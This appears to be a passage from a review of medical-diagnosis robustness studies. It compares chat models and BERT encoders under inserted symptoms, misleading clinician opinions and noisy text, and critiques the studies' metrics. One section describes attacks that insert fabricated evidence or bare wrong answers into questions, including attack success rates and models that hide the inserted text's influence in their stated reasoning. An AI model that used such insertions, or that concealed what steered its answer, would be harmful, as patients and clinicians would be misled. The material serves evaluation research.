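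Yu and colleagues also define two summary scores. The first is the average of accuracy on ordinary single cases and the two pair scores. The second multiplies that accuracy by the square root of the product of the pair scores, so a model that fails either task scores low. The published values don't follow these definitions. For GPT-4o, the second formula gives about 0.16, but the paper lists 0.285, which comes from using single-patient accuracy in place of the pair scores. Two smaller models also have a convergence pair score above their single-patient accuracy, which is impossible if both figures cover the same patients. The low pair scores are probably real, but the exact figures and the ranking of the models need confirmation.

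Nobody altered the patients, so the correct diagnosis still holds, but the data may not always establish it. The correct answer is a diagnosis code from the patient's stay, while the model receives only early measurements. Three physicians judged the structured data sufficient for reliable diagnosis. But the diseases include sleep disorders and degeneration of the neck vertebrae, which blood tests and vital signs do little to identify. Some errors on these diseases may reflect missing evidence rather than a failure to weigh the available evidence.

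Yes-or-no answers don't rank diseases, but the models also output a confidence level for each answer. A tester could ask about every disease for one patient and rank the diseases by the model's confidence that the patient has them. The models might perform better when tested this way. When the researchers lowered the confidence needed for a "yes", the share of sick patients that GPT-4o recognized rose from 52% to 65%. Some of the diseases it missed were therefore just below the original threshold and might still rank near the top.

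### A clinician's wrong opinion

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested how wrong opinions affect models' ranked lists of diagnoses, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 "models" it lists are eight models, most of them tested at several settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Each model first read the case alone and returned a ranked list of three to seven diagnoses. It then read the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, and an instruction not to mimic the clinician. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct disease from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They ran every version 20 times.

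The text of the case does not change in this design, so the correct diagnosis clearly stays the same. If a colleague did not mention a disease, that might justify ranking it slightly lower, since a doctor who suspected it would have listed it. It would hardly justify dropping the disease from a list of up to seven diagnoses.

The share of lists containing the correct disease fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 models. GPT-4o's share fell from 56.6% to 26.8% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 44.5% to 27.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The correct disease also came first significantly less often in 13 models. The clinician's list and next steps changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

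The correct disease appeared in the top three less often in all 21 models, but its average rank worsened in only 17. This could happen if the average covers only lists that include the correct disease. Suppose a model ranks the disease 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6 in five cases. The disease is in the top three in four cases, and its average rank is 3.0. After the misleading input, the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the last list omits the disease. It is now in the top three in only three cases, but its average rank over the four remaining lists has improved to 2.5. Counting the missing disease as eighth would show that the average had worsened to 3.6.

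The study defines average rank as the disease's position in the model's list, which fits this explanation, but gives no rule for handling missing diseases. Gains elsewhere in the ranking could also have offset the losses, but missing diseases are the more likely explanation because most models left the correct disease off the list more often.

More reasoning helped only some models. The table shows by how many percentage points misleading input changed the share of lists containing the correct disease. Where the study reports only the shares, the change is the difference between them.

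| Model | No reasoning | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −10.4 | −5.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-80B | −11.7 | one setting only | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −3.1 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.2 | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | −0.7 | +0.2 |

GPT-5's loss shrank with every increase in reasoning. The two Claude models did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and Sonnet did hardly better at its highest setting than without reasoning. Testing at only one reasoning setting can therefore make a model look either fragile or robust.

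Misleading input may also have affected Sonnet less because it was familiar with some of the cases. For the 31 cases published before its training data ended, Sonnet without reasoning included the correct disease in 74.8% of its lists without misleading input and 75.8% with it. For the 30 later cases, the share fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. The other three Sonnet settings show the same pattern. The study's text reports no significant advantage for older cases in any model, but its supplementary data list the difference between older and later cases after misleading input as significant for all four Sonnet settings. The later cases may be harder or different, and GPT-5 at its highest setting lost more accuracy on older cases. Still, Sonnet's average loss of 3.2 points may understate the effect of misleading input on a new patient's diagnosis.

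Real doctors' mistakes affected GPT-4o much more in some cases than in others. The researchers gave it 25 unedited diagnostic write-ups, covering five cases, in which doctors in an earlier trial had missed the correct disease. In three cases, GPT-4o included the correct disease every time, with or without the doctor's input. With that input, its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5% in the fourth case and from 90.0% to 2.2% in the fifth. An average over all five would hide that GPT-4o almost always missed the correct disease in one of them, so a report on an insertion test should show the results for individual cases as well as the mean.

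The clinician in these tests left out the right disease but did not argue for a particular wrong one. In a further experiment, the researchers had each model choose a single final diagnosis instead of a ranked list, then presented a clinician's argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis in 97.0% of runs and Llama in 99.6%. GPT-5 did so in 45.7% of runs without reasoning and in 5.6% to 7.3% with it.

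Greater resistance did not always mean better judgement. When GPT-5's diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, the model switched in 86.4% of runs without reasoning but in only 26.3% at the highest reasoning setting. Part of its resistance to wrong opinions may therefore be a general tendency to keep its answer.

Giving reasons for the wrong diagnosis also had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up the correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician listed supporting findings, and in 16.5% when the clinician only named the decoy. For Sonnet without reasoning, the corresponding figures were 42.9% and 73.9%. The researchers suggest that Sonnet may examine an argument critically but accept a bare statement as a clinician's authoritative judgement. They did not test this explanation.

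### Bare wrong answers and fabricated evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared assertion and evidence by adding one sentence after the answer options in 8,627 multiple-choice questions. In one version of each question, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In another, it only named that option, as in "The correct answer is D." The bare answer is closest to a wrong opinion. The fabricated claim resembles contradictory evidence, except that it is false and often concerns medicine in general instead of the patient.

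The bare answer misled all three tested models more than the fabricated claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the targeted wrong option in 5.2% of questions with nothing added, 21.5% after the fabricated claim and 48.6% after the bare answer. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.3% after the claim and to 44.0% after the bare answer.

The attack success rate can count every correct answer that becomes wrong (the untargeted rate) or only those that change to the decoy (the targeted rate).

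| Model | Fabricated evidence, untargeted | Fabricated evidence, targeted | Bare answer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.9% | 58.2% | 66.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.5% | 35.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.3% | 16.6% | 43.5% |

After fabricated evidence, 86% to 88% of the new wrong answers were the decoy, so the models were following the inserted claim and not just making more random errors. The targeted rate is also less sensitive to random variation. On a subset of questions that the small DeepSeek model had first answered correctly, repeated runs with nothing added gave a wrong answer 20.5% of the time but the decoy only 5.2% of the time. On the same subset, 69.4% of answers changed to the decoy after fabricated evidence and 86.0% after the bare answer.

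A ranked list allows the same distinction if the tester records the ranks of both the decoy and the correct disease. If chest-wall pain rises to first place and pulmonary embolism drops to second, the rib tenderness has changed the model's ranking. If embolism drops and chest-wall pain stays where it was, the cause may be random variation or the presence of extra text, and the control insertion can help to identify which.

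The effect of a bare answer depended heavily on its stated source. The share of GPT-5.4's answers that matched the decoy rose by 71 points when the decoy supposedly came from a guideline, by 53 points when no source was given, and by only 4 points when it came from the patient. Patients' opinions thus had little effect on GPT-5.4's answers, although patients' false accounts of their symptoms lowered its accuracy by 19 points in *MedDialBench*. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast makes sense because patients usually know their symptoms better than their diagnosis.

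Inserting a bare wrong answer, such as "The correct answer is D," into an exam question doesn't change the facts, so the original answer is still correct. But the sentence looks like an answer key, and a model that chooses D may be following the user's instruction rather than making a medical error. Doctors' notes rarely contain such sentences, so an ordinary wrong opinion in a note could have a smaller effect. Fabricated evidence, however, can change which answer is correct. One inserted claim was that revised guidelines had shortened the minimum duration of mania to five days. If that were true, bipolar I disorder, the supposedly wrong option, would be correct. A model can reject the claim only by relying on its training over the text.

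To find out when the inserted sentence takes effect, Linzmayer and Elhadad studied the reasoning that the small DeepSeek model writes out before it answers. They selected 40 cases in which it had chosen the decoy without mentioning the inserted sentence, half with fabricated evidence and half with a bare answer. They then took these steps:

1. Cut the written reasoning at regular points.
2. Place the part before each cut under the original question, without the inserted sentence.
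3. Have the model finish the reasoning 30 times from each point, and count how often it chooses the decoy.

Because the inserted sentence has been removed, any remaining tendency to choose the decoy must come from the reasoning written so far. The chance of choosing the decoy typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning (0.35) with fabricated evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through (0.72) with a bare answer. Fabricated evidence seems to change how the model interprets the case from early on, while a bare answer affects the conclusion more directly. The experiment had no comparison with reasoning written without an inserted sentence, so the late rise may partly reflect when this model normally settles on an answer. It also covered only one small model.

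A doctor may be unable to spot this influence in the model's explanation. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible response failed to mention the bare answer 87% of the time and the fabricated claim 52%.

None of these four studies tested a model released in autumn 2026. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, released in March, and the only study with ranked lists used older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer systems might do better still, since GPT-5.4 resisted fabricated evidence far better than the two open models, but higher accuracy on clean cases does not guarantee less disruption. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model with cooperative patients and lost the most accuracy when patients fabricated.

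## Comparing encoder models with chat models

Nearly all results on inserted text so far concern chat models. A study comparing them with encoder models would have to insert symptoms, score ranked lists at several cutoffs and test both kinds of model on the same cases. No study found so far does all three. The closest, the unreviewed write-up on GPT-3.5 and ClinicalBERT, counts how many diseases leave the list but doesn't track the correct one. The comparison therefore has to rely on how each kind of model produces its ranking and on studies that altered texts in other ways.

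### How an insertion moves an encoder's ranking

The BERT models of Sadi and colleagues get from a patient report to a ranking in four steps:

1. Software splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and places a special marker in front of them.
2. The encoder gives each token a vector and repeatedly adjusts it according to the other tokens. The marker's final vector, which has 768 numbers in the standard BERT model, serves as a summary of the whole report.
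3. Two further layers turn this vector into 49 scores, one for each disease.
4. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives the ranked list.

Leaving out some constants, the third step is:

scores = W₂ × tanh(W₁ × h)

Here *h* is the marker's vector, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights that the model learned in training, and tanh converts each number to one between −1 and 1. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) then converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. A higher score always gives a higher value, so this conversion doesn't affect the order.

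An inserted symptom has no score of its own. Its tokens change the marker's vector, which can change all 49 scores at once. In this invented example, disease A is correct:

| Disease | Score on clean text | Change | Score after insertion | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| B | 2.4 | +1.1 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The inserted sentence raised disease A's score from 3.0 to 3.2 and disease B's from 2.4 to 3.5, so B now ranks above A. A tester who tracked only A would see an apparent improvement. Both diseases stay far above the 0.5 threshold that Sadi and colleagues used, so the suggested differential contains the same diseases as before, and the swap changes their ranks but not the F1. The changes of 0.2 and 1.1 apply only to this text, because a sentence's effect depends on the tokens around it.

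Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that many diseases have similar values at the top of an encoder's list. On ordinary test cases, the standard BERT model gave the correct disease a value of at least 0.95 in 97.0% of cases but ranked it in the top five in only 76.1%. In at least 20.9% of cases, therefore, the correct disease reached 0.95 but ranked sixth or lower, which means at least six diseases had values between 0.95 and 1. An insertion could reorder these diseases without pushing any of them below 0.95. It is unclear how easily this could happen, because the conversion from scores to values compresses high scores. Every score above about 2.9 gives a value above 0.95, so the scores may be further apart than the values.

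### When the text exceeds the limit

Sadi and colleagues' encoders read at most 512 tokens, a common limit for BERT models, and any text beyond that is cut off. Suppose the note about the woman with pulmonary embolism fills the limit exactly and ends with "Her left calf is swollen." The rib sentence has eleven words and a full stop, so inserting it near the start pushes at least the last 12 tokens past the limit, including the sentence about her calf. Embolism may then fall in the ranking because the model never received one of the best signs of it, even if rib tenderness itself had no effect.

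The control insertion reveals this problem only if it pushes out the same text as the symptom does. Near the token limit, the control must therefore have the same number of tokens as the symptom. Matching the number of words is not enough, because two eleven-word sentences can have different token counts.

The input limit can also hide disruption. If a note is already too long and the tester adds the symptom at the end, the encoder never receives it. Its list of diagnoses stays the same, so the encoder looks stable. A chat model, which can usually read the whole note, may look worse only because it received the symptom.

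Real notes are often too long for an encoder with a 512-token limit. *Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) used 90 hospital notes from MIMIC that averaged 870 tokens, so such an encoder would process about 59% of an average note. Notes that language models wrote from DDXPlus records averaged 410 tokens, which leaves room for an extra sentence.

For the hospital notes, Vijayaraj used Clinical-Longformer, an encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. It saves computation by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours. The longer limit keeps both the swollen calf and a symptom added at the end in the input, but the added symptom can still change the scores.

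### How a chat model arrives at its list

A chat model also turns a note into tokens and vectors, but it then calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each disease it names therefore depends on the note, the instructions and any diseases it has already named. If rib tenderness leads the model to write "chest-wall pain" first, it may continue with other causes of chest-wall pain and leave out pneumothorax. An encoder's score for pneumothorax doesn't depend on which disease comes first.

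A chat model can also write out its reasoning before it lists diagnoses. It might write that an itchy scalp lasting several months has nothing to do with sudden breathlessness. The model then generates the list from text that includes this reasoning, which should make a scalp disease less likely to appear. But it could just as fluently write that the tender ribs explain the pain on breathing and that the woman must have hurt her calf in the same accident. In the granite countertop case that Cai and colleagues described, gpt-oss-120b dismissed the irrelevant detail, while Llama 3.1 8B based its diagnosis on it.

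Written reasoning gives a chat model an extra chance to discard an inserted symptom, but also an extra way to be misled by it. An encoder has no such step, so it can discount a symptom such as an itchy scalp only if it has learned in training to give such sentences little weight. No head-to-head test shows which effect of written reasoning is larger on a ranked list of diagnoses.

### Tests of encoders on their own

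Sadi and colleagues tested four ready-made encoders that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on DDXPlus. Besides the 100 reports written with a doctor's help, they made two altered versions of the ordinary test cases. In one, half of the sentences about symptoms and medical history contained typos. The other left out 50% to 100% of the sentences about medical history. The table gives each test's F1, which ignores the order of the diseases. The last column shows the same encoders after training on more varied text.

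| Encoder | Ordinary cases | Typing errors | History removed | New reports | New reports, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| DistilBERT (smaller) | 97.0% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.7% | 65.3% | 68.4% |
| BERT trained on discharge summaries | 97.4% | 93.6% | 96.7% | 64.7% | 70.1% |

Removing medical history lowered F1 by less than one point, so these encoders rely mainly on symptoms. An inserted symptom may therefore disrupt their diagnoses more than an inserted item of history, such as an old operation. A tester could check this by inserting one of each into the same cases.

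For the varied training, Sadi and colleagues changed 30% of the training reports. In half of these, GPT-3.5 paraphrased 40% of the sentences. In the other half, they replaced anatomical terms with synonyms or plainer words, such as "upper abdomen" for "epigastric". F1 rose by 3 to 8 points on the new reports and hardly changed on the ordinary cases. Most of the gain came from the encoders finding more of the diseases in the reference differential. DistilBERT, for example, found 72.8% of them, up from 61.3%. But the changes affected only wording, so they gave the encoders no practice at ignoring irrelevant symptoms.

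DistilBERT ranked the correct disease among its top five in 77.0% of ordinary cases, 78.1% of cases with typing errors and 75% of the new reports. This hit rate at 5 fell by only 2 points from the ordinary cases to the new reports, while F1 fell by 36. The new reports describe different patients, and with 100 of them the hit rate is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Even so, DistilBERT would look fragile in a study that used F1 to score the set of diseases and stable in one that checked whether the top five included the correct disease. A comparison with chat models therefore has to use the same measure for both.

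An older study shows that even uninformative changes can affect encoders. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) tested ClinicalBERT and two other clinical language models on four tasks, none of which involved diagnosis. The researchers added typing errors, substituted abbreviations, changed verb tenses and made 13 other kinds of small change. One word-level change lowered ClinicalBERT's scores by 5.6 to 8.5 points, depending on the task, and up to four changes lowered them by 10.6 to 13.4.

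One of these changes repeated a word, as in "no seizure seizure activity". It is the closest of the changes to a control insertion because it adds text but no information. The repetition lowered ClinicalBERT's accuracy at judging whether one clinical sentence followed from another from 82.4% to 79.0%. The task used pairs of sentences, so one extra word made up a larger share of the text than it would in a full note.

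### A flip rate that seems to measure agreement

Vijayaraj's method, LAPD, tests an encoder and five chat models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma-27B, on the same notes. It masks findings, negates them, replaces terms with synonyms or changes numbers by 5% to 15%, but never inserts a symptom. The chat models suggest a diagnosis for each note. The encoder, which was not fine-tuned, turns each note into a vector, and a simple classifier uses the vector to predict a disease. Both approaches produce a single diagnosis rather than a ranked list.

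Vijayaraj defines the "latent diagnosis flip rate" as the share of notes for which the classifier's prediction changes after the edit:

flip rate = notes whose predicted disease changes ÷ all notes

With no edit, both predictions come from the same text, so the rate should be zero. The published values are:

| Edit applied to all findings | Synthetic notes | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.69 |
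| Masked | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Negated | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Replaced by synonyms | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Numbers changed | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The values seem to measure agreement, probably the share of notes for which the classifier and the chat model give the same diagnosis, because they start high and fall as the text changes. In the conclusion, Vijayaraj describes the fall as the classifier no longer reliably following the chat model, which supports this reading.

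If so, the encoder-based classifier and the chat models diverged when findings disappeared, but we can't tell from the values which of them changed its diagnosis. The change may also have been correct, because masking chest pain removes evidence. Swapping in synonyms is a more informative test because it should preserve the meaning. Agreement on synthetic notes still fell from 0.91 to 0.73, so in some notes either the classifier or the chat model must have reacted to wording alone.

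### Studies that test different kinds of model

The Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark comes closest to a direct comparison on diagnosis. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a clean, a rambling and a very rambling version of each patient's complaint. They fine-tuned BERT, ClinicalBERT and Flan-T5 on clean text and scored a single diagnosis per case. Flan-T5 writes its answer as text, but it can't stand in for a chat model because it is much smaller and was fine-tuned for this one task.

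| Version of the complaint | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium noise | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| High noise | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

Mama and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 was the most robust, followed by BERT and then ClinicalBERT, but that order holds only at medium noise. At high noise, BERT lost 19 points, ClinicalBERT 12 and Flan-T5 10. All nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 240, which was probably the size of the test set. If so, Flan-T5 and ClinicalBERT were only two cases apart at high noise.

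Some of the noise resembles misleading symptoms. In the published example, a patient with psoriasis complains of sensitive skin and dented nails. The very rambling version adds hives from a scarf, a high pollen count and a new cat, all of which suggest an allergy. But it also adds hesitations, digressions and a different tone, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the misleading details.

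*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT (a BERT model trained on biomedical papers). The study reworded 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and scored how similar the responses were to the correct answers, how many were valid and how many followed the instructions. None of these scores measures how many diagnoses were correct. The conclusion reports 94% to 95% accuracy after rewording, but those figures match the share of valid responses.

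Alkaeed names BioLlama3, a medical version of Llama 3, as the most robust model. But by one of the two similarity measures, BioLlama3 lost 8.0 points when sentence structure changed, as much as BioBERT, more than ClinicalBERT (4.5), and far more than the ordinary Llama 3 (2.8) or GPT-3.5 (2.3). The encoders were not fine-tuned, and an encoder without a trained final layer can't choose or write an answer. Alkaeed doesn't explain how these encoders produced their responses, so the results can't support a ranking of the two kinds of model.

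Encoders may differ partly because some learned from clinical text and others from general text. Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search*, tested this with 19 models that turn text into vectors. GPT-3.5 reworded the official descriptions of 100 diagnosis codes ten times each, and each model had to match the new wording to the original description. The best general model's closest match was correct for 84.0% of the rewordings, compared with 64.4% for the best clinical model. The test did not include inserted symptoms.

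Whether a model had learned to compare sentences explains the results better than its subject matter does. Averages calculated from the published scores show this:

| Training | Number of models | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Includes comparing sentences | 6 | 79% |
| Clinical text, no such training | 9 | 49% |
| General text, no such training | 4 | 42% |

PubMedBERT, which was trained on medical papers, recognized reworded diagnoses in 48.9% of cases. After further training on a general search task, it reached 78.1%. Clinical-Longformer reached 46.9%, so its longer input limit didn't make it better at this task.

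The clearest contrast between encoders and chat models comes from outside medicine. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) had models find and classify the words that mark events in Bangla news. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same clean sentences, then tested them on error-prone speech transcripts and on text with simulated typing errors. The table below shows F1 averaged over event types. The "noisy" columns average the scores on those two tests, and mixed training adds transcripts to the clean sentences.

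| Model | Clean text | Noisy text | Drop | Noisy text after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 70.6 | 59.2 | 11.4 | 65.8 |
| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | 68.9 | 54.3 | 14.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (chat) | 60.6 | 56.6 | 4.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 57.6 | 54.9 | 2.7 | 64.0 |

The encoders scored higher than the chat models on clean text, but their scores fell more on noisy text. XLM-R Large lost about four times as many points as Llama but still had the highest average score on noisy text. A user who only wants the most correct answers would choose it, although Gemma did better on the transcripts alone.

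The larger chat models clearly did better than the encoders when typing errors affected the word that marked the event. When errors affected only the surrounding words, most differences were no longer significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller chat models. An inserted symptom changes only the text around the real findings, so it may not cause the large losses that the encoders showed when errors affected the event word.

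### A fair comparison

A fair test has to remove every difference between the two kinds of model that isn't part of the question. The main conditions are:

| Condition | How to meet it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease list | Give the chat model the encoder's 49 disease names | The correct disease can lose places to diseases that the encoder can't suggest |
| Same cases and insertions | Keep every altered note within 512 tokens, and test longer notes separately | The encoder may miss the symptom or lose real findings |
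| Fine-tuning disclosed | Test the chat model as released and again after training on the encoder's cases | A difference in training looks like a difference between kinds of model |
| Clean accuracy reported | Give hit rates before and after insertion at every cutoff | A model with few correct diagnoses looks stable because it has little to lose |

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* meets part of this standard by keeping the correct diagnosis and the candidate diseases fixed when it adds text. It adds irrelevant text, repeated text, and paraphrases of findings already in the case. A paraphrase would be a useful second control here. A sentence about a parking ticket is unlike anything in the DDXPlus training reports, so an encoder's output may change just because the sentence is unfamiliar, whereas a chat model's training data includes many such sentences. A paraphrase of the woman's breathlessness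 would add length in familiar clinical language.

Fine-tuning is the hardest condition to match between encoders and chat models. Sadi and colleagues trained their encoders on about 1,000 patients for most diseases, so the encoders learned which symptoms accompany which diseases in that dataset. A chat model as released relies on general medical knowledge, which may not match the patterns in the dataset. Training the chat model on the same patients removes the encoders' advantage but produces a model that few doctors would use, so both versions belong in the results.

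A comparison should also include the models' settings. *MedDialBench* tested four of its chat models with extended reasoning off, but kept it on for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which doesn't work without it.

A hypothetical comparison of 100 cases at cutoff 3 shows how clean accuracy changes the interpretation. In this example, no model gains a hit after the insertion.

| Model | Hits on clean text | Hits after insertion | Disruption | Hits lost among the 65 cases that both models got right |
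|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 90 | 78 | 12 points | 6 |
| Chat model | 70 | 64 | 6 points | 5 |

After the insertion, the encoder still has the correct disease in its top three more often than the chat model, although its diagnoses are disrupted twice as often. In the 65 cases that both models originally got right, the correct disease dropped out of the top three almost equally often for each. The encoder's other six losses come from 25 cases that the chat model missed even before the insertion. These may be harder cases, in which the correct disease was only just in the encoder's top three.

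A second clean run would show how many of the chat model's five losses are random, and a bootstrap can test whether the two disruptions differ by more than chance.

### Which claims survive these conditions

Some differences between encoders and chat models follow from how the models work, so a tester can assume them without a comparative study. An encoder ranks a fixed list of diseases, gives the same ranking each time for the same input and, unless it is a long-context model, accepts at most 512 tokens.

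Inserted symptoms have not yet been proven to disrupt encoders more than chat models. Sijan and colleagues' results and BERT's larger losses in the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark are consistent with such a difference, but neither study isolated the effect of an inserted symptom or scored a ranked list of diseases. The claim that chat models are safer because they can reason about a symptom has no better support. Chat models lost accuracy in most of the tests with red herrings and false symptoms, and those tests included no encoders.

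Clinical training doesn't reliably make an encoder more robust to noise. ClinicalBERT did worse than BERT at medium noise but better at high noise. Sadi and colleagues' discharge-summary model scored about the same as ordinary BERT on the new reports.

The best-supported claim is that varied training text makes encoders more tolerant of unfamiliar wording. When Sadi and colleagues changed only the training text, keeping the encoders, disease list and test reports the same, all four encoders improved. Sijan and colleagues found a similar benefit for noisy text in a different task and language. Neither study trained an encoder on reports with irrelevant symptoms, such as an itchy scalp, so the benefit may not extend to those reports.

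## Checking that a stable model still responds to symptoms that matter

Low disruption is desirable only if the model also changes its list when the evidence changes the diagnosis. A program that printed the same ten diseases for every patient would have zero disruption at every cutoff. Real models can also be stable without being responsive. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 rarely gave up a correct diagnosis under pressure from a clinician, but it also rarely accepted a correction.

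Some robustness tests measure only stability. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) proposes three measures of how much a model's answers and confidence vary when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The program with the fixed list would show no variation on any of them.

### The paired check

The remedy is to give the model two altered versions of each case, one with an addition that should not change the list of diagnoses and one with a change that should. For the woman with pulmonary embolism, the harmless addition is the itchy scalp. In the other version, the tester could replace her swollen calf with "Breath sounds are absent on the right, and tapping there sounds hollow." Those are signs of pneumothorax. Replacing the swollen calf works better than keeping it, because it would still point to a clot and little else in the note does. The Bayes calculation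 used for writing insertions can confirm that pneumothorax should now rank first.

Scoring this version at a cutoff can go wrong. Pneumothorax was already second on the woman's clean list, so if a success means "pneumothorax is in the top three", the program with the fixed list passes. The score has to depend on the order of the two diseases:

responsiveness = cases where the new correct disease ranks above the old one after the change ÷ cases where the old one ranked above the new one on clean text

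The table shows invented results for three models on 100 cases, in all of which the old disease ranked higher on clean text.

| Model | Correct disease keeps its rank after the irrelevant symptom | New disease overtakes the old one after the real change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a fixed list | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reacts to every symptom | 40 | 95 | 38 |
| Weighs the symptoms | 92 | 88 | 82 |

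The last column has to be counted case by case, because a model with rates of 92 and 88 out of 100 could have done both in anywhere from 80 to 88 cases.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a version of each test on the same six models, using 150 single-answer MedQA questions. To test stability, they put a phrase giving the patient's race and sex in front of the question. The answers with and without the phrase differed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. To test responsiveness, they asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a particular wrong option correct, and then to answer the new version. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, MedGemma 27B changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly raised the heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

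The 25.3% is a weaker measure of responsiveness than it seems, because the model wrote the change as well as answering the changed question. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from a man to a woman and then kept its answer. It was right to keep the answer, since the patient's sex doesn't alter the finding in question, but it had chosen the wrong edit. The target was also the first option that differed from the model's answer, so in some questions there may have been no small change that would make the target correct.

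The stability figure also has two problems. The added phrase gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even when the case was about a newborn. And even without the phrase, some answers would have changed on a second run.

No clinician checked the 900 edits. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of them, but it may be an unreliable judge. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), it approved 47.9% of 142 outputs that human reviewers had confirmed as clinically wrong. A tester who wants to know whether a model responds to evidence should therefore write the changes in advance and have clinicians approve them, as with inserted symptoms.

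### MedEinst: replacing the finding that decides the case

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, did write the changes in advance. The name comes from the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the problem has changed. Like the look-alike patients in *SUP-MIMIC*, the two cases in each pair share most of their findings but have different diagnoses. The difference is that Chen and colleagues constructed one case from the other, in four steps:

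1. From 226,814 DDXPlus records, they kept those in which the probabilities of the correct disease and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5 percentage points.
2. A language model turned each record into a first-person account, called the control case.
3. A language model then found the detail that best separated the correct disease from its rival and replaced it with one from the rival's profile in DDXPlus. The result is the trap case, in which the rival is the correct diagnosis.
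4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the trap case, and the pair stayed in if at least two of them agreed that it pointed to the rival.

This produced 5,383 pairs covering all 49 diseases. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of them, and 96.1% met their standards for plausibility, correct diagnoses and minimal editing.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the control case, he has had a spontaneous pneumothorax before, and pneumothorax is the correct diagnosis. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. In both cases, he has relatives who have had a pneumothorax. The baseline model diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

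Chen and colleagues' main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs where the model diagnoses the control correctly and gives the same disease for the trap ÷ pairs where it diagnoses the control correctly

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the controls correctly, but got both cases right in only 15.8% of pairs. Its Bias Trap Rate was 51.9%. These rates don't cover every pair, because a model can also switch from the old diagnosis to another wrong one. The last two columns below, calculated from the published figures, separate these outcomes.

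| Model | Controls correct | Of those, keeps the old disease (Bias Trap Rate) | Of those, switches to the new disease | Of those, gives some other disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

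Lingshu-7B has the lowest Bias Trap Rate of the 15 models, but it switches to the right disease less often than GPT-5. Its rate is low mainly because many of its answers name neither disease. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the effect, but GPT-5 and Claude give correct responses equally often, so the conclusion depends heavily on which wrong answers count. A report on responsiveness should give both the share of correct switches and the Bias Trap Rate.

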